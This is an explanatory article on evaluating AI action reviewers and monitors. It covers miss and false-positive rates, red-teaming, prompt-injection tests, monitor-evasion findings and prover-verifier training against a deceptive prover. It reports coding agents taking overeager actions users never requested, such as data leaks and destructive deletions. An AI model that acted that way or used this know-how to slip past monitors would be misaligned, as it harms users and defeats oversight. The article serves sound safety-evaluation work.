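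The same formula gives a much lower threshold for blocking dangerous actions. Suppose an unsafe deletion would lose 50 hours of work, and the agent recovers from a false block by itself, with no checking and a loss equivalent to five minutes of a person's time. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 600. Auto mode's 17% precision is far above that threshold, but the extra blocks made by the filter alone would fall below it, because only about 1 in 780 would stop an unsafe action. The threshold would be higher if a false block forced a person to intervene.

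If a code reviewer misses a bug, tests or a colleague may still catch it before the code reaches users, whereas a command runs as soon as an action reviewer approves it. This favors high recall in an action reviewer. But its false positives are also more disruptive, because a mistaken block stops the agent, while a developer can ignore a mistaken review comment. The case for high recall therefore depends on whether the agent or the user can recover quickly from a mistaken block.

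How often developers act on the code reviewer's comments roughly indicates how useful it is. At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% for code written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. These rates don't measure precision, since a developer may ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change, but they show that the reviewer regularly finds things people consider worth fixing.

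OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses while training models to write code. It designs them to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts that they will be over-sensitive, because no developer has to read their false alarms. Anthropic can likewise make auto mode's filter much more suspicious than the reviewer as a whole, because the filter's false positives go to the reasoning stage before they reach the agent or the user.

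## Testing the reviewer

A reviewer's false positive rate and miss rate need different test cases. If one action in a thousand is unsafe, 10,000 ordinary actions include about 9,990 safe ones, enough to measure false positives, but only about ten unsafe ones, too few to measure misses. A set of attacks contains many unsafe actions but no ordinary work. Neither set shows what an opponent would try after the reviewer blocks a few attempts. Developers therefore combine several kinds of test.

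| Test cases | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | How often the reviewer blocks safe work | Its miss rate, because unsafe actions are so rare |
| Real unsafe actions | Misses on harm that agents already attempt | Harm that nobody noticed |
| Synthetic cases | Misses on rare harms, from a large sample | Whether real agents would act this way |
| Attacks by opponents who adapt | That a weakness exists | That no other weakness exists |

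### Ordinary traffic

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions and measured a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 40 calls. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the sample, is about 0.3% to 0.5%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because calls from the same session resemble one another and so provide less information than independent calls. The result also comes only from Anthropic's staff and servers. A company whose systems the reviewer doesn't recognise could see far more false positives, and would have to test the reviewer on its own traffic to find out.

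Somebody also has to decide which blocks were mistakes. OpenAI used its users' decisions as the standard. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests that Codex users inside the company had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them.

Because users sometimes approve unsafe actions by habit, this standard can rank a careless reviewer above a perfect one. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests, five of them unsafe, and users approve all 995 safe ones and four of the unsafe ones. A perfect reviewer would deny those four and score 99.6%, while a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The 0.9% of user-approved requests that the reviewer denied at OpenAI could therefore include unsafe requests as well as false positives. A person could quickly tell them apart by reading the denials, since there are only about nine for every thousand approved requests.

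### Real unsafe actions

Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or where somebody or something had flagged it afterwards. The full reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. For a measured rate p and n cases, one common confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nine misses in 52 cases give an interval of about 9% to 30%, so the reviewer might miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three. The same miss rate in 208 cases would narrow the interval to between 13% and 23%.

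Collecting 208 cases is hard. If one action in a thousand is unsafe and the reviewer misses 17% of those, a person reading randomly chosen actions would find one miss in about 5,900. Developers therefore depend on cases people have already noticed, and the reviewer may overlook the same actions that people do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem with a monitor that looked for cheating in AISI's evaluations. It estimated the monitor's misses from cheating that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

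Anthropic also used the 52 overeager actions when designing the reviewer, to help decide how cautious to make the quick filter and which parts of the transcript to show. Choosing the best of several designs on these cases favours one that did well on them by chance, so the true rate may be slightly worse than 17%.

Even so, this small set has an advantage over the larger ones because agents really proposed these actions while trying to help. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number". It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run without permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reads every request.

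### Synthetic cases

Synthetic cases can cover harms that have rarely or never happened. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, for example by posting it to a website, pushing it to an untrusted repository or putting credentials in a web address. The reviewer missed 5.7% of them, with a confidence interval of about 4% to 7%, much narrower than the one for the real actions. But the interval only accounts for chance in the sample, not for any difference between the generated leaks and the ones that agents or attackers would attempt.

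Trębacz and colleagues report Auto-review's recall separately for different threats.

| Test | Harms covered | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | Unintended data transfer, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, main result | Running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | The same, plus destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% |
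| MonitoringBench, hard version | Whole runs containing an attack | 96.1% |

OpenAI put the higher injection figure, which excludes deletion and tampering, in its main results. The lower figure, which includes them, is in a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many cases are in each category, but if deletion and tampering made up half of the full set, Auto-review's recall on them would be only about 81%.

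If the researchers are right that many of the extra cases Auto-review allowed were too minor to block, those cases were mislabeled. Correcting the labels is reasonable, but someone should check every label in the test set without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. Rechecking only the misses can never lower the measured recall, because any trivial cases the reviewer blocked would still count as successes.

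Auto-review caught fewer overeager actions than injections in the three main categories, probably because an overeager action serves something the user asked for, so the reviewer has to work out where the permission ended.

On MonitoringBench, a published set of agent runs for testing monitors, OpenAI counted an attack as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in the run, even a harmless one. A reviewer that wrongly rejected 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, would have a 39% chance of rejecting at least one of 50. The 96.1% catch rate on MonitoringBench is therefore hard to compare with recall on single actions.

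### Auto mode against human approvers

A 17% miss rate is easier to judge next to that of the people the reviewer replaces. For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Once per session, the study replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

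The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals are enough to work out how the decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The results suggest that a tired human approver adds little behind the reviewer. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed, so blocking every command that either rejected would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

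The testers also showed fatigue within sessions. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but it may not hold for other users. The testers may have been less careful than a developer working on a live system, because they had no files or customers of their own at risk, or more careful, because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the sessions repeated a few commands, auto mode's 89% rests on less evidence than 1,053 different cases would provide.

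The experiment also measured only one kind of error. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the result has to be read alongside the 0.4% false-positive rate, which came from a separate test of a version in March. The experiment also compared the reviewer with people who approve prompts quickly. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

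### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in actual use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model graded them on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured the severity of the harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

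Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment with testers, this analysis covers real projects and damage. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and users care about the risk in any session. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the order seen in flagged sessions. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates needed to compare the risk across all sessions.

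Users also chose their own mode. An engineer who works on live databases may keep manual approval on because mistakes there can do serious damage, and those sessions would then contain more severe harm no matter who approved the commands. Assigning users to a mode at random would remove this problem. Without that, the analysis supports the experiment's result only modestly.

### Finding, fixing and retesting

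People who attack the reviewer can find weaknesses that ordinary sessions would take years to expose. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot of this kind of red-teaming. Neither company says who paid for it. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot as a way to develop Apollo's methods. Apollo sells monitoring software and plans to run similar campaigns for other developers.

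Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Its three sets of cases covered general failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. The work followed a loop:

1. Apollo looked for attacks that the reviewer allowed.
2. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations.
3. Anthropic changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it the extra context about repositories and data described earlier.
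4. Apollo tested the new version on separate attacks that Anthropic never saw.

On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set matters because a developer can make a reviewer catch known attacks without fixing the weakness that let them through. In an invented example, a reviewer misses 12 of 100 shared attacks and 12 of 100 held-out ones. The developer adds a rule for each of the 12 known misses and changes nothing else. The reviewer then misses none of the shared attacks but still misses 12 held-out ones, so the combined miss rate falls from 12% to 6%. That looks even better than Anthropic's result, but the reviewer is no better at catching new attacks.

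The separate result on held-out attacks rules out this explanation for auto mode. If the old version had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, catching half of those and missing 2% of the ones it had caught would leave a miss rate of about 8%, close to the combined figure. Most of the improvement therefore seems to extend to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

It is less clear whether the reviewer got better at telling attacks from ordinary traffic, because Anthropic did not publish the new version's false-positive rate. The new version newly missed 2% of attacks, which suggests that more than the threshold changed, since a reviewer that only became stricter should still block everything it blocked before. Random variation between runs could also explain some of those misses. Running both versions on the same ordinary traffic would answer the question directly.

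A held-out set also loses value with use. Once a developer has read the failures or used scores on the set to choose between fixes, the next version is partly fitted to the set, and the testers need new cases. Apollo Research expects to repeat its campaigns when a developer releases a new monitor or when models become riskier.

The pilot also raised the question of how to count misses. Apollo asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Suppose the reviewer allows an edit that would leak a password, then blocks the command that publishes the edited file. Scoring each action gives one miss and one catch, while scoring the attack as a whole gives only a catch, because the reviewer prevented the leak. Anyone who publishes a miss rate needs to say which method they used, because scoring by attack will usually make the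 reviewer look better.

Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its models would do unprompted. As with any measured miss rate, a determined opponent could also push it higher.

Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of attacks can matter in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*. They tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production. With the same setting and tasks, the measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23% depending on how they generated the attacks. They had developed every attack against substitute monitors, so an attacker can evade a reviewer even without having practised on it.

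A developer who had run only the easiest of these tests could have reported a miss rate of 0.5% in good faith. According to Griffin and colleagues, a measured miss rate is evidence about deployment only if the evaluator can explain why the test attacks are a good substitute for real dangerous behaviour, and making that case convincingly is still an open problem. Test attacks can also contain telltale signs, such as an agent mentioning a "side task" that isn't in the instructions the monitor sees. These signs can affect the monitor's verdict, but a real attack might not contain them.

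The agent can change as well as the attacks. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A reviewer that did well with last year's agent is therefore worth retesting with this year's, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

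### Prompt-injection tests on both products

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against Claude Code and Codex. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm to the user, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

| Agent | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
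|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

These rates measure the agent and its safeguards together. If the agent ignores the planted instructions, the attack fails and the reviewer has nothing to catch. The three Claude models faced 2,160 attempts without auto mode, so a 0.09% success rate means that about two succeeded. The test is therefore very informative about how well these models resist injection, but it provides almost no evidence of how well auto mode's reviewer would catch a hijacked agent.

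The Codex result is more informative about the reviewer because more attacks succeeded without it. Of 720 attempts, about 137 succeeded with full access and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of 69%. That is useful protection, but well below the 99.3% recall that OpenAI measured on its own synthetic injections. The two tests used different attacks. They may also differ in how many harmful actions reached the reviewer, since Auto-review checks only certain requests and the scenarios included web browser tasks, on which OpenAI's models did worse.

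The software developer Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than accidental damage, called Anthropic's announcement "big claims". If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But each scenario was run ten times, and runs of the same scenario are far from independent. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

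The choice of attacks may also have helped one side. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, then used them on models they had not been tuned for. This could have favoured OpenAI if attacks tuned on a Claude model work best on other Claude models, or Anthropic if its newer models had learned to resist the attacks that worked on the older one. Tuning attacks separately against each product would have made the comparison fairer and the test harder for both.

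Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the results do not reflect the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning effort, and the Claude models ran at high effort.

The comparison also went out of date quickly. The testers used the versions available on 17 July 2026, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the week before the results appeared, which could change the results. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluated whether the model respects Auto-review. That evaluation doesn't show whether Auto-review catches unsafe actions, because an agent that always accepts a refusal can still have a harmful request approved.

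In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The August figures come only from Claude Code. An assistant that handles email or documents proposes different actions, so the error rates may differ there.

### Training a verifier against a deceptive prover

Red-teamers look for weaknesses in an existing reviewer. An earlier line of research included the opponent in training. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems. A smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct.

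The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers alternated between training the verifier on solutions from both roles and training the prover against the improved verifier.

This is a practical version of the completeness and soundness described earlier. The verifier practices accepting good work from the helpful prover and resisting deception from the sneaky one. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People checking solutions under a time limit also got better at judging the helpful prover's work, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

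A developer could train a reviewer of actions in the same way, with one model proposing unsafe actions and another learning to block them. The main difficulty is labelling. The researchers could tell automatically when the sneaky prover had fooled the verifier because maths problems have known answers, but there is no known answer to check when the question is whether a user consented to deleting a branch. If the labels are wrong, the reviewer will learn to block actions that users wanted, or to allow ones they didn't. This training also doesn't bound the soundness error, because the verifier learned to resist only the deceptions that its own provers discovered.

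SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes an internal system that finds weaknesses in agents. It tries a prompt injection, reads the target model's response and adjusts its next attempt. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which models learn by competing. It can run many more attacks than a human team, so it is practical to repeat the search after every fix. However, GPT-Red targets OpenAI's models, and testing a reviewer requires an opponent that also tries to get the injected action approved.

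### Judging a published claim

Someone deciding whether to rely on a reviewer can put these questions to any published error rate:

1. Which versions of the reviewer and the agent did the testers use, and with what settings? A result for one product or one month may not hold for the next.
2. Does the claim give both error rates for the same version?
3. Where did the unsafe cases come from? Real ones may leave out whatever nobody noticed, and generated ones may not resemble what agents do.
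4. How many different cases were there? One miss in 20 cases looks like a 5% miss rate, but the 95% interval runs from 1% to 24%. Ten runs of one scenario add much less information than ten scenarios.
5. Who decided which actions were unsafe, and had they already seen the reviewer's verdicts?
6. Had the developer seen the cases, or used them to choose between designs? If so, look for a separate result on held-out cases.
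7. What happened to the same attacks without the reviewer? If the agent resisted nearly all of them on its own, the reviewer deserves little of the credit.
8. What is the rate a share of? It could be all actions, only those that reached the reviewer, whole sessions, or only the sessions that another system had flagged.
9. Could the attackers see the reviewer's decisions and try again, and how much time did they have? Without this, a low miss rate may only mean that the attacks were easy.
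10. Who paid for the test, and who could stop its publication? A developer's own test can be sound, but an outside group that chooses its own cases and publishes whatever it finds has less reason to leave out a bad result.
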